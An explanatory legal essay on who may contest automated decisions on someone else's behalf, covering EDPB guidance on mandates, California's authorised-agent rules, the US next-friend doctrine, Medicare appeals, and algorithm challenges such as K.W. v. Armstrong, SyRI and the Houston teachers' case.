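Under the EDPB's guidelines, an organisation that receives a request through a representative must be able to show that the representative is authorised. National law can relax this for some professions. For example, where a country trusts lawyers to state truthfully whom they represent, the organisation only has to check that the lawyer is on the bar's register. For other representatives, the EDPB recommends collecting suitable documents and asking for more if there are reasonable doubts about the representative's identity.

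The organisation has a strong reason to be careful, because giving personal data to someone without the right to see them can amount to a data breach. Turning away a genuine representative is usually much less risky for it, since the affected person may give up and few people will complain to a regulator about an unanswered letter. Vague rules on proof of authority therefore tend to lead to refusals, even when everyone is acting in good faith.

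The EDPB has dealt with one version of this problem, which arises when people use a portal to send access requests to many companies at once. A company that receives such a request must first make sure that the portal is acting legitimately for the person, and it must handle the request on time. But it need not send the data to the portal. If the portal's security looks inadequate, the company may use its own procedure to give the information to the person directly.

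When a representative challenges a decision, replying only to the affected person protects their privacy but can leave the representative uninformed. Suppose the lender writes only to Mr Capone, offering to reconsider if he sends a payslip within two weeks. He assumes that the charity is handling it, while the charity is still waiting for a reply. The lender could avoid this by telling the charity that it has replied and when any deadline expires, without repeating the personal details.

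### How a mandate ends

National law also determines when a mandate ends. In most countries the person can withdraw it at any time, and it normally lapses when the task is complete or either party dies. In some countries an ordinary mandate also lapses when the person loses the mental capacity to give one. This is a serious weakness for someone with a progressive illness, who may need help most after the mandate has lapsed.

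If Mr Capone changes his mind, he should tell the lender as well as the charity, and the lender should have an address for such messages. The UK government says delegated requests can be difficult to check when consent has been "updated over time" or exercised through automated tools. The paper describes a service, Smarter Contracts, that lets people grant and revoke permissions as they go, and Australia's Consumer Data Right scheme lets people withdraw their consent to share data at any time. An expiry date on a paper form is cruder, but it stops an old authorisation from being used years later in a different dispute.

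### California's authorised agents

California's privacy law is more open about who may act. The state's regulations, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, define an authorised agent as a natural person or business entity a consumer has authorised to act for them. The friend and a commercial claims company would both qualify. The UK government notes that California does not accredit agents. An app is neither a person nor a business, so it would have to act through the company behind it.

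Under the regulations, when an agent asks a business to delete, correct or disclose a consumer's data, the business may ask for proof that the consumer gave signed permission, according to Prighter's *Authorized Agents*. It may also require the consumer to verify their own identity or confirm the permission directly. These checks do not apply to an agent who holds a power of attorney under the state's Probate Code, but a business may not insist on a power of attorney. The regulations also require businesses to avoid asking for extra information where they can, to delete any they collect as soon as practical after processing the request, and not to charge the consumer or the agent for verification, according to Prighter's section *General Rules Regarding Verification*.

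California has since added rules on automated decision-making technology. They took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025). However, businesses that use the technology for significant decisions don't have to comply until 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). A Californian in Mr Capone's position therefore could not yet rely on the rules in early December 2026.

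The new rules generally let consumers opt out of a business's use of automated decision-making technology for a significant decision about them. Under myctrl.tools' *7221(j)*, an agent may submit the opt-out with written permission signed by the consumer, and the business may refuse if the agent does not provide it. A business may not make the consumer open an account or give more information than the opt-out requires, according to myctrl.tools' *7221(e)*. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, in *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, counts the opt-out among the requests for which businesses may not demand proof of identity. This makes sense because an opt-out reveals nothing about the consumer, so an impostor gains little from making one.

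Opting out keeps the software out of a decision, whereas contesting asks someone to change the result. California's closest equivalent to Article 22(3) is an exception to its opt-out rule. The National Law Review explains that a business need not offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The permission in 7221(j) covers only opt-outs, so an agent who wants to appeal has to rely on the general rules for authorised agents. The broad definition of an agent supports such appeals, and a consumer can easily strengthen the agent's position by naming appeals in the signed permission.

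An older trial suggests that clear rules on agents do not guarantee that companies will cooperate. Consumer Reports (2021), a US consumer organisation, acted as an authorised agent for volunteers who wanted companies to stop selling their data. It invited 1,079 of its Californian members, and those who joined filled in a web form, confirmed their email address and telephone number, and digitally signed a permission letter. A month earlier, it had asked the companies how they wanted to receive the requests, and ten of them (48 percent) replied.

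The trial covered 21 companies, according to the CDP Institute's *Consumer Reports Study uses authorized agents, but still finds big opt-out challenges*. Some claimed that the opt-out did not apply to them, others added steps, and 57 percent eventually confirmed that they had stopped selling all or some of the data. The companies knew that a well-known organisation was watching them, and the request required no judgement. A friend who asks a lender to overturn a refusal could reasonably expect more resistance.

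### What happens when checks are weak

Companies that hesitate over third-party requests can point to a real risk of impersonation. In *GDPArrrrr* (2019), Pavur and Knerr tested whether the right of access could help an identity thief. One of them sent 150 organisations a deliberately vague access request in a partner's name and tried to get by with weak proof of identity. *Feedbacks on Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (Lauradoux and Santos, 2022) reports that 24 percent disclosed personal data. That would be 36 organisations if the percentage refers to all 150, and fewer if it refers only to those that held data about the partner.

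Lauradoux and Santos summarise several similar tests. Di Martino and colleagues (2019) persuaded 15 of 55 organisations, including banks, to release data to the wrong person. They edited the name, photograph and date of birth on an identity card, forged the sender's address on emails, or claimed to need urgent help with a hacked account. Cagnazzo and colleagues first got companies to change the address on a customer's record and then requested the data from the new address. Ten of 14 companies sent personal information, which included sensitive data in seven cases.

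Asking for an identity document did not solve the problem. Bufalieri and colleagues (2020) sent 25 organisations an identity card altered to look obviously false, with some details blacked out. Twenty-one accepted it and released the data. The other four rejected the blacked-out copy, but accepted the same false card with all its details visible and released the data too.

In the newest of these tests, in 2021, Di Martino and colleagues went back to the organisations that had failed in 2019. Although they had told each one how to improve its checks, about half still leaked data. Some staff defended their procedures by citing advice from their national regulator. The problem may be smaller now, because the EDPB adopted its final guidelines in 2023, after the test.

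In all these tests the impostor pretended to be the affected person rather than presenting a false mandate. If an organisation accepts a crudely altered identity card from someone who claims to be Mr Capone, demanding a notarised mandate from the charity will stop very few thieves, because a thief will write in Mr Capone's name. The demand will mainly burden honest representatives.

### What strict checks cost

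Lauradoux and Santos draw on earlier research to list the main risks in handling access requests. These include disclosing data to the wrong person, denying access to the right person, and using the identity check to collect more data than the organisation had before. The EDPB gives the example of a bank that asks a customer to have his identity certified by a notary before it will tell him what data it used to judge his creditworthiness. Because this costs the customer money and makes it harder for him to exercise his rights, the EDPB considers it an excessive burden unless it is necessary, suitable and in line with national law.

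The Board also regards copies of identity cards as generally inappropriate for checking who someone is online. Where a copy is justified, for example because the organisation holds medical data, the Board says people should be able to hide the parts the organisation does not need. Lauradoux and Santos objected to this advice when it was a draft, arguing that hiding details makes the check less reliable because a genuine card with black bars across it is hard to tell from a forged one. The Board kept the advice in the final version. Lauradoux and Santos do agree with the Board that a card sent from a distance is poor evidence, since nobody can compare the photograph with the sender's face.

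Checking a representative's authority can also delay a challenge. Mr Capone may lose the purchase he needed the loan for while the lender asks the charity for one more document. Strict checks are hardest for people without a current passport, a printer or a fixed address, who are often the people who need a representative.

### Matching the check to the request

Much of the danger in the experiments came from releasing data, which a challenge does not always require. The lender can accept the charity's payslip, have an employee look at the application again and write to Mr Capone with the result. If the mandate turns out to be false, he will have had a review he did not request and a confusing letter. The lender should demand better proof before it sends the charity his file, or lets the charity accept an offer or withdraw the challenge. The EDPB's guidelines support this graduated approach,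 since under them organisations should weigh the type of data, the nature of the request and the damage that an improper disclosure could do.

Whether a mistake can be undone also matters. AFC, an industry body, objected to California's proposed rules for a platform through which people can ask data brokers to delete their data. It argued that the rules contained almost no requirements for verifying agents and could lead to deletions nobody had requested. Its members have an interest in keeping data, but the objection is sound on this point because a broker cannot easily restore deleted data. A lender that changes a decision because of a false mandate can reverse the change, at least until it has paid out the money.

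When an organisation does need proof, it can often get it without new documents. In one of the EDPB's examples, an electricity company doubts a caller's identity and sends a one-time code to the mobile number it recorded when the customer opened the account. The lender could adapt this to check a mandate by telling Mr Capone that the charity wants to contest its refusal on his behalf and asking him to confirm. The message would also let him object if he never wanted a representative. California's rule on direct confirmation works similarly for requests to delete, correct or disclose data.

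The contact details must predate the request, or the lender will fall for the change-of-address trick that Cagnazzo and colleagues used. Even old details are unsafe if a controlling partner reads Mr Capone's messages. Some people cannot receive a code because they have no telephone or have lost the number they registered. The lender could accept a signed form from them and send its confirmation by post, or let them confirm the mandate in person at a branch.

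## When may relatives, carers or doctors act without authorisation?

Suppose Mr Capone is unconscious in hospital when Naboo's repayment order arrives, and he has two weeks to appeal. He cannot sign a mandate. If the benefit office insists on one, it will reject his sister's letter, and the order may become final before he wakes up. Young children, people with advanced dementia, prisoners cut off from the outside world and people who have died cannot authorise anyone to appeal for them either.

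A court can examine each would-be helper and decide whether that person should speak for someone who cannot speak for themselves. A statute can instead list relationships, such as parent or treating doctor, and let anyone in one of them step in. Examining each helper may take more time than Mr Capone's sister has, but a fixed list also lets in relatives who are unsuitable.

### The next-friend test

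A next friend is someone a court allows to sue on behalf of a person who cannot do so themselves. The US Supreme Court explained who qualifies in *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990). Arkansas had sentenced Ronald Simmons to death, and he refused to appeal. Jonas Whitmore, another prisoner on the state's death row, tried to appeal for him.

Under the Court's test, a next friend must give an adequate reason why the person cannot act, such as inaccessibility or mental incompetence, and must be "truly dedicated" to the person's best interests. The Court noted a suggestion in earlier cases that the two must also have a significant relationship. The next friend must prove all this, and the person remains the real party to the case.

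Whitmore could not give an adequate reason, because the state courts had found Simmons competent, and Simmons had told the trial court that he understood his possible grounds for appeal and did not want to use them.

Someone who relies on third-party standing needs an injury of their own, but a next friend does not. The Court gave this as a reason for being strict, because without limits anyone with a general objection to government action could get into court by claiming to be somebody's next friend. The opinion called such people "uninvited meddlers", a phrase borrowed from an earlier judge.

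Most of these cases concern habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging a detention. But federal court rules also let a next friend sue for a child or an adult without capacity who has no appointed representative.

### A father and two strangers

The Northern Alliance, a force allied with the United States, captured Yaser Hamdi in Afghanistan and handed him over to the US military, which later held him in a naval brig in Norfolk, Virginia, as an alleged enemy combatant. He was born in Louisiana and might still have been a US citizen. In May 2002 the local public defender, Frank Dunham, asked a court to release him, calling himself Hamdi's next friend although the two had never met or spoken. Christian Peregrim, a private citizen from New Jersey, filed a similar petition because he thought the detention was unlawful. Nobody disputed that Hamdi was unable to petition for himself, so the appeals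 court only had to consider the two men's connection with him.

Chief Judge Wilkinson (2002), in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, rejected both men because a next friend must have some significant relationship with the prisoner, and neither did. He did not doubt Dunham's sincerity, but he saw no principled way to tell a sincere stranger from a publicity-seeker, who could also contact the family and profess dedication. Dunham had admitted that Hamdi might say he was not interested.

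By then Hamdi's father had filed his own petition. The same appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, later wrote in its *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* opinion that he "plainly had a significant relationship with his son". The father's case reached the Supreme Court, so turning away the strangers did not deprive Hamdi of his hearing. The Court held in 2004 that a citizen detained as an enemy combatant must have a fair chance to contest the facts behind the detention.

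Requiring a significant relationship could easily prevent a challenge on someone else's behalf. Wilkinson acknowledged that the case might have been different if Hamdi had had no significant relationships. *Unnamed & Unchanged* (Harman-Heath, 2020) points to a harder case, in which the government withholds a detainee's name. Nobody can prove a relationship with a person they cannot identify, so secrecy alone makes the test impossible to meet. A program that flags people in secret has a similar effect, because a sister cannot contest a decision that neither she nor her brother knows about.

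Relatives are sometimes unsuitable to act on a person's behalf. In 2010 the First Circuit, another federal appeals court, let a suit go ahead on behalf of foster children over Rhode Island's child welfare system. According to the state's Child Advocate, the adults close to the children either had potential conflicts of interest or declined to take part, so she had looked for other people to act as next friends. A strict relationship rule would have left these children with no one to sue for them.

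### When the person refuses

Utah sentenced Gary Gilmore to death in October 1976, and he told his lawyers not to appeal. His mother, Bessie Gilmore, applied to the Supreme Court as his next friend on 2 December, four days before the execution date. The Court granted a temporary stay so that Utah could respond. On 8 December Gilmore's lawyers filed a response that disputed her right to act for him, and the Court ended the stay.

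Chief Justice Burger (1976) wrote in *Gilmore v. Utah* that because the son had appeared in his own case, his mother had no standing to act for him. The only possible exception was if he was not competent to give up his appeal, and the state courts had found him competent. So even a devoted mother could not override her competent son's decision when his life was at stake. A benefit claimant who tells his sister to stay out of a dispute over money has at least as good a claim to be left alone.

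Justice Thurgood Marshall, one of four dissenters, doubted that the evidence of Gilmore's competence was good enough. He pointed out that Gilmore had attempted suicide, that the state employed all the experts who had pronounced him sane, and that no adversarial hearing had tested their opinions. The only doctor to assess him after he announced his decision had relied on his records and a one-hour interview. Marshall's objection also applies to much smaller disputes. A benefit office that saves money when a claimant doesn't contest its decision should not be the only judge of whether he is competent to make that choice.

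### Rules that go by relationship

The UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) uses a fixed list. Section 20 requires online services to let users and "affected persons" easily report content they consider illegal or, on services that children can access, harmful to children. The Act uses "affected person" in its own sense. It means someone in the UK who does not use the service and who is

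- the subject of the content,
- a member of a group with a certain characteristic that the content targets,
- a parent of, or another adult responsible for, a child who uses the service or is the subject of the content, or
- an adult who helps another adult to use the service, where that adult needs the help and is a user or the subject of the content.

The definition covers a daughter who helps her father with his tablet because he has dementia. It does not require her to have his consent, prove dedication or hold a power of attorney.

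However, she can complain about less than he can. Under section 21, both users and affected persons may complain about illegal content that a service has left up, but only the user concerned may complain when the service takes down their post or warns, suspends or bans them. If the platform's software suspends her father's account by mistake, only he may complain under the Act. This leaves a gap for the people the definition was meant to help, because someone who needs help to use a service will probably also need help to contest a suspension.

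Unlike the Act, Australia's cyber-bullying legislation lets a child choose a helper. A parent or guardian may complain to the regulator for a child, as may anyone else the child has authorised. A teenager who does not want her parents to see the messages can therefore ask a teacher or an older cousin to complain for her.

### Doctors who appeal for patients

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. They often require prior authorisation, meaning that the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Right to a reconsideration*, a doctor who is treating the patient may ask the insurer on the patient's behalf to reconsider a refusal, "upon providing notice" to the patient but without a signed mandate.

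The arrangement makes sense because the doctor has the medical records, understands the insurer's criteria better than most patients, and often hears of the refusal first. The doctor may also have a financial interest in the treatment, so notifying the patient gives them a useful chance to object.

Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of these denials, up from 7.5 percent in 2019. Insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 percent of the roughly 470,000 appealed denials.

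KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest insurers denied 12 percent of non-urgent requests in 2025 and reversed 67 percent of appealed denials. The reversal rate ranged from 40 percent at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90 percent at Centene. The average is lower than in earlier figures, but this does not show that appeals have become harder to win, because the analysis leaves out smaller insurers and appeals over urgent requests.

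A reversal does not always mean that the insurer misjudged the case. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the necessary documents, which a doctor is well placed to supply. We also can't infer from these reversal rates how many of the other 3.6 million denials were wrong, since people presumably appeal their stronger cases first. Neither analysis separates doctors' appeals from patients' appeals, so the effect of the doctor's right to appeal is unknown.

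The figures also do not show how many refusals came from software. Insurers do not have to report why they refused a request or reversed a refusal. KFF thinks the typical response time of about one day partly reflects artificial intelligence and electronic systems, but a program that sorts requests quickly may not be the one that refuses them.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) concerns a proposed class action which alleges that UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program, nH Predict, to deny post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in breach of patients' insurance agreements. A spokesperson for the company told Becker's, a health-care news outlet, that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

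In March 2026 the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven disputed categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then moved the deadlines for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action, so a ruling on what the program did is some way off. Separately, KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) describes two reports by a federal inspector general that found high denial rates for some post-acute services. A faulty program could explain high rates, but so could strict human reviewers.

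### Idaho's duty to find a representative

Rules like these do nothing for a person whom nobody steps forward to help. A federal judge dealt with that problem in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the Idaho case over care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. K.W., one of those adults, sued through a next friend, D.W. K.W. and 15 others represented about 3,600 people who were eligible for institutional care but lived at home or in the community with help from Medicaid.

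The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains how the state set each person's budget. An assessor visited the person, usually together with a guardian or family member, and ticked boxes on a form about matters such as eating, toileting and nursing. Software then converted the answers into a dollar amount. Every calculation began with a fixed amount, which was $24,476.75 for one woman's 2011 to 2012 budget. The software subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of where she lived, and made further adjustments. It then put the result directly into the notice that the state sent her.

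The state had built the formula on poor data. It began with 3,512 records but could use only 733. One of the discarded records gave a participant a budget of 24 million dollars. The state estimated that the formula set budgets too low for 10 to 15 percent of participants, or hundreds of people. Participants could previously ask for a human review of the software's figure, and reviewers raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered, but the state had since abolished that step.

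Few participants could manage the appeal that remained. A programme manager first reviewed the file and could raise the budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, a phrase the state had not defined. If she refused, the state did not explain why. Participants could see parts of the assessor's scoring booklet but could not use it at a hearing, because the state accepted the publisher's copyright objection. So someone who thought the assessor had added up the scores wrongly could not prove it.

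The manager testified that the state did not expect participants to read the notices alone, since they had guardians and planning teams. But almost 39 percent had no legal guardian or conservator, and 859 of those did not live with a close relative either. When lawyers asked how the state made sure that such a person's appeal got filed if nobody volunteered, she answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything." A service coordinator who had handled appeals testified that hearings took two to four hours, plus many hours of preparation, and that none of her clients could cope alone. Until 2009, the state's rules provided for paying coordinators to advocate for participants.

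Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled on 28 March 2016 that the appeal process and the unreliable formula both violated the constitutional guarantee of due process. He ordered the state to plan improvements to the formula and to test it regularly. The state had to let participants use the scoring booklet in an appeal. Before it reviewed an appeal or confirmed a cut, it also had to get a commitment from a competent person to help the participant. A relative, guardian or volunteer could fill this role, but the state could not assume that one would be available.

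According to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, Medicaid now trains and pays support brokers and service coordinators to represent people in budget appeals. Some of them might be cautious about arguing against the programme that pays them, but participants may choose anyone else. While the state works on a new system, each person keeps the highest budget they have had since July 2011.

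Fixing the formula has taken much longer. The state agreed in a 2016 settlement to finish a fair system by 2020, and the judge later set a final deadline of 2022, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The state missed both dates. In 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. People who can appeal with help and keep their old budgets in the meantime can wait far more easily than people with neither.

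### Challenges for the dead

Some patients die before their dispute with the insurer is settled. Families of two dead patients began the nH Predict case in 2023. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists the estates of three people and the trustee of a family trust among the plaintiffs. Whoever administers an estate takes over the dead person's claims, at least those that the law allows to survive, rather than acting as a next friend. They can recover money but not the care.

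Debts work similarly. If Mr Capone died, his executor could contest the repayment order because the money would come out of the estate. No official would have to guess whether Mr Capone would have approved.

The neighbour's "benefit cheat" post is a harder case, because the estate loses no money from it. The Online Safety Act requires the largest services to tell parents how to ask for information about a deceased child's use of the service. That may help parents find out what happened, but it gives them no right to have a decision changed.

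Families have stronger rights over some AI imitations. Since January 2025, California's Civil Code has banned putting a digital replica of a dead celebrity's voice or likeness in a film or recording without consent, with exceptions for uses such as news and satire. The rights last for 70 years after death. The holders can claim at least 10,000 dollars, but only for uses after they have registered with the state. If several relatives share the rights, those holding more than half must consent to a use. The law covers only people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or because they died, so Mr Capone's family would have no claim under it over a fake video of him confessing to fraud.

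### Controlling and hostile relatives

The relative who steps in may be the person the affected person most needs protection from. A son might contest a cut in his father's benefits because he spends the money himself. A former partner might offer to help with a woman's appeal in order to learn her new address. Idaho's formula created a less obvious conflict by giving a larger budget to someone who needed "total support" than to someone who needed some assistance. A mother who wanted more paid care therefore had a reason to describe her adult daughter as less capable than she was, though the daughter might have preferred a smaller budget to being described that way.

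An untrustworthy relative can still be right about the decision. If the office has miscalculated the father's benefit, it should correct the error even though the son pointed it out. The danger lies mostly in what the relative learns from the case and can decide in it.

Notifying the affected person is the simplest safeguard, and Medicare Advantage already requires doctors to do it. As with checking a mandate, the message must go directly to the person, not through the helper, and the person must be able to understand it. Idaho sent its participants notices that it did not expect them to read alone. A visit or a phone call would have been better for them than another letter.

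The person affected should therefore be able to veto a challenge brought on their behalf. For a competent adult, *Gilmore* supports an absolute veto. If the person lacks full capacity, the body hearing the challenge should consider their choice of helper separately from the challenge itself. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, capacity is assessed for a particular decision at a particular time. A man who cannot follow a benefit calculation may still be able to say that he does not want his brother involved. The office should then find him another representative, as Idaho must, rather than drop the appeal.

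Limits on disclosure are harder to set, because some appeals require the whole file. Nobody could have contested an Idaho budget without the scoring booklet, which recorded whether the person could control their bowels and whether they hurt themselves. But, as with an unproven mandate, officials can accept a relative's letter, suspend the deadline and withhold the file until they have heard from the affected person or checked that the relative is suitable.

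Mr Capone's sister needs little more than that. Her letter, with proof that he is in hospital, could suspend the order without anyone disclosing his earnings to her. When he wakes up, he can carry on with the appeal, sign a mandate for her or UPU, or pay.

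## When can an association or union challenge an algorithm used on its members?

Mr Capone's sister can ask the benefit office to look at his case again, but she cannot show that the office's program flags foreigners too often. UPU might be able to, since it hears from many claimants and can pay a statistician. To use that evidence in court, though, UPU must first persuade the judges to hear its case.

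### Eleven answers to the Capone case

In the *Italian Journal of Public Law*, one or two scholars for each legal system predicted whether UPU could take part in the Capone case, whether its discrimination argument would count, and whether it could get the code. The case is invented, but their predictions rest on real statutes and rulings.

| Legal system | May UPU join or sue? | On what ground? | Can it see the code? |
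|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Probably both | Its statutes and its actual work cover the interest | Unlikely, but perhaps figures by nationality |
| Spain | May join | Right to intervene | Slight chance |
| Italy | May join; may sue if its interest is independent of Mr Capone's | Its statutory purpose | May request operating documents |
| United States | Probably | The *Hunt* test for associations | Uncertain |
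| Austria | May use Mr Capone's rights if it represents him; may request information itself | His rights; its role as a "social watchdog" | Not if confidential, but figures by nationality |
| EU law | May join, only to support his arguments | Direct interest in the result | No right to an explanation under the AI Act |
| France | Answer covers access only | Right to administrative documents | No, because of an exception for fraud prevention |
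| Estonia | No, but may support his case | No standing | Not addressed |
| Germany | No | Claimants must assert their own rights | Not addressed |
| China | No | Only those with a direct legal interest may sue | No, but his own suit could force the state to disclose parameters |
| United Kingdom | Probably not | Only a "victim" may sue under the Human Rights Act | Not addressed |

France is hard to classify. De Bellis counts it among the systems where UPU would lack standing, but the French expert wrote about access to the code and did not discuss whether UPU could join the case.

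No expert was confident that UPU would get the code, even where it could take part, but some thought it could get more useful information. Zußner (2026), in *A Biased Fraud Detection Algorithm*, thinks an Austrian authority would have to tell UPU how many people with and without Naboo nationality the program had flagged, as long as the answer revealed nothing confidential. UPU's complaint is about those totals, and the code alone might not reveal the bias, since a program can disadvantage foreigners without containing any rule about nationality.

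A country can be strict about who may sue over discrimination but generous about how it must be proved. Chinese law bars organisations like UPU from suing the government in the public interest, and lets prosecutors do so only in listed fields such as food safety and the environment. But the Chinese expert thinks that if Mr Capone sued for himself, the government would have to show that its program did not treat foreigners unfairly.

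### Opposite answers in the Netherlands and Germany

A Dutch administrative court would ask whether UPU is a legal person, whether its statutes cover the interest at stake, and whether it does real work for that interest besides going to court. Verboeket and van den Brink think UPU would probably pass and may be better placed than Mr Capone to show discrimination. If UPU raised a plausible suspicion, the authority would have to prove that its data and program did not discriminate unlawfully. In an exceptional case, the court might refuse to let the authority use what its check of Mr Capone had found.

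Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that a claimant in Germany must normally assert that a decision infringes their own rights, which usually stops organisations from suing for their members. Parliament has made exceptions for environmental cases, consumer claims against companies and access for disabled people, but none for benefit claimants. UPU also could not act as Mr Capone's counsel, because Germany's equality statute lets anti-discrimination bodies do so only on listed grounds, which do not include unemployment or nationality.

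The pattern would not help Mr Capone even if he raised it himself. German courts do not let someone keep a benefit they were not entitled to just because the office failed to check others. The office can also use what it found through an unlawful screening method.

The German reasoning is sound for the repayment order, but it means a judge almost never examines the program itself, because each person can contest only their own order. UPU could complain to the federal anti-discrimination office or lobby the labour ministry, which can tell the benefit office to review the program but does not have to. Dutch law avoids this gap in court review by letting a civil court examine the program separately.

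### The American test

In the United States, an organisation's right to sue for its members is called associational standing. The Supreme Court set the test in *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), a dispute about the labels on apple crates. An association may sue if

- its members could have sued for themselves,
- the interests it wants to protect are relevant to its purpose, and
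- neither the claim nor the remedy requires individual members to take part.

Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman, who answered for the United States, think UPU would probably meet all three conditions. Mr Capone has lost money and could sue, and UPU exists to help people like him. The last condition limits what UPU can argue. It could challenge a pattern of discrimination across its membership, because the proof would come from the program and its figures, but it could not sue just to show that the program was wrong about Mr Capone, because proving that would require him and his work history. Claims for compensation usually fail for the same reason, since each member has lost a different amount.

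The benefit cases that Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman cite offer UPU less support than they might seem to. Claimants brought the cases about Michigan's MiDAS, Idaho's care budgets and a similar Arkansas system as class actions, so they did not rely on an association's standing. The cases show that US judges will examine a benefit algorithm, but also that a win may settle little. The Arkansas claimants argued that the state had not followed the proper procedure when it adopted its system. While the appeal was pending, the agency followed that procedure to issue a new rule, and the case became moot.

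The U.S. Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on the abortion drug has made it harder for associations to rely on an injury of their own. The medical associations in that case had also sued on their own behalf, and the Court held that neither their objections to the regulator's actions nor the money they had spent gave them standing. UPU therefore could not base a lawsuit on its statistician's bill and would need a member who has been harmed.

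If the Court adopted Justice Thomas's doubts about associations suing for their members, associations could no longer challenge algorithms this way. ABA Journal's *Justice Thomas questions associational standing; would his view end diversity challenges?* reports that this would also end a series of lawsuits against diversity programmes, so the change would hurt associations across the political spectrum. Bloomberg Law's *Abortion Pill Ruling on Standing Raises Hurdles for Trade Groups* (2024) reported that lawyers increasingly expected lower courts to scrutinise business associations' claims of harm. But no other justice joined Thomas's opinion, and Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman still treated *Hunt* as the law in 2026.

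The limit on universal injunctions may matter more in practice. If a court's order protected only UPU's members, UPU might have to identify them to the benefit office, which some would not want.

### The SyRI case

The Dutch SyRI case shows that organisations can successfully challenge a system without having its code or finding anyone who knows the system flagged them. SyRI linked files from municipalities, the tax authority, benefit agencies and other bodies to find people worth investigating for fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing and property. The state explained that its model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for less probable ones, and that a total above a fixed threshold produced a potential hit. The authorities could keep a report on someone for two years without telling them.

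Seven claimants sued in 2018. The The Hague District Court (2020) admitted four of them:

- the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, a human-rights organisation,
- the Civil Rights Protection Platform,
- Privacy First, and
- an umbrella organisation of independent psychotherapy practices.

The state objected to the psychotherapists' organisation, arguing that SyRI could not process medical data. The court let the organisation stay in the case because SyRI could use other data that might concern the therapists' patients, such as data on a person's return to work. The court turned away a national council of benefit clients because it was a consultative body without legal personality. FNV, a trade union confederation, joined the case in support but made no claims of its own.

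The last two claimants were writers, and the court did not admit their claims because they could not show a concrete link between SyRI and their own lives. Few people could have, because the law did not require the state to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report on them. The organisations did not have to prove that SyRI had flagged any particular person, so this secrecy did not prevent them from suing.

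The state also withheld the risk model, the indicators and the data used in each project, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour if they knew them, so the court could not check the state's claim that SyRI merely compared existing records using a simple decision tree.

The judges accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the state should use new technology against it. But they found that the legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, because it did not fairly balance that right against the fight against fraud. People flagged by SyRI could hardly defend themselves without knowing what had counted as suspicious. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that it would link fraud with low income or an immigrant background. Outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards dealt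 with that risk. The court also objected that SyRI could draw on almost any kind of personal data, and that no independent body reviewed a project before it began.

The court left the organisations' request for disclosure of the models to a separate administrative procedure. It also refused to order the destruction of all the data collected, partly because that decision depended too closely on individual circumstances. *Hunt* draws a similar line between a pattern and one member's case.

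Formally, the legislation stopped being binding only for the four organisations and the people whose interests they promote. But one of them, Privacy First, promotes the interests of all Dutch citizens, so this restriction left out very few people.

### Teachers against a secret score

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017), a union with more than 6,100 members challenged the software that the school district used to rate its teachers. The software, SAS's EVAAS, compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. The resulting score placed the teacher in one of five bands, and a score below minus 2 counted as "well below" average.

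These scores affected teachers' appraisals and jobs. Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014. In 2012 the district made low scores a reason not to renew a contract, and set a target of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

SAS treated its code as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district, which did not check the scores itself. The district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having much better access to the code than an individual teacher would have. Even a proven mistake was hard to correct, because the district would have had to rerun the whole analysis, which could have changed other teachers' ratings.

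An appeal by one teacher would have been a poor way to challenge the scoring software. The union's president found 12 members whose contracts the district had terminated over low scores. All had resigned, retired or moved to another post without going through termination proceedings, so none of their cases had tested the software. The union could test it in their place because the order it sought would stop the district from using the scores to dismiss teachers, rather than compensate particular members. The district did not contest the union's standing.

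The court allowed the union to go to trial on its claim that the district had denied teachers a fair procedure by withholding what they needed to check their scores. It rejected the union's other claims, including the argument that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching.

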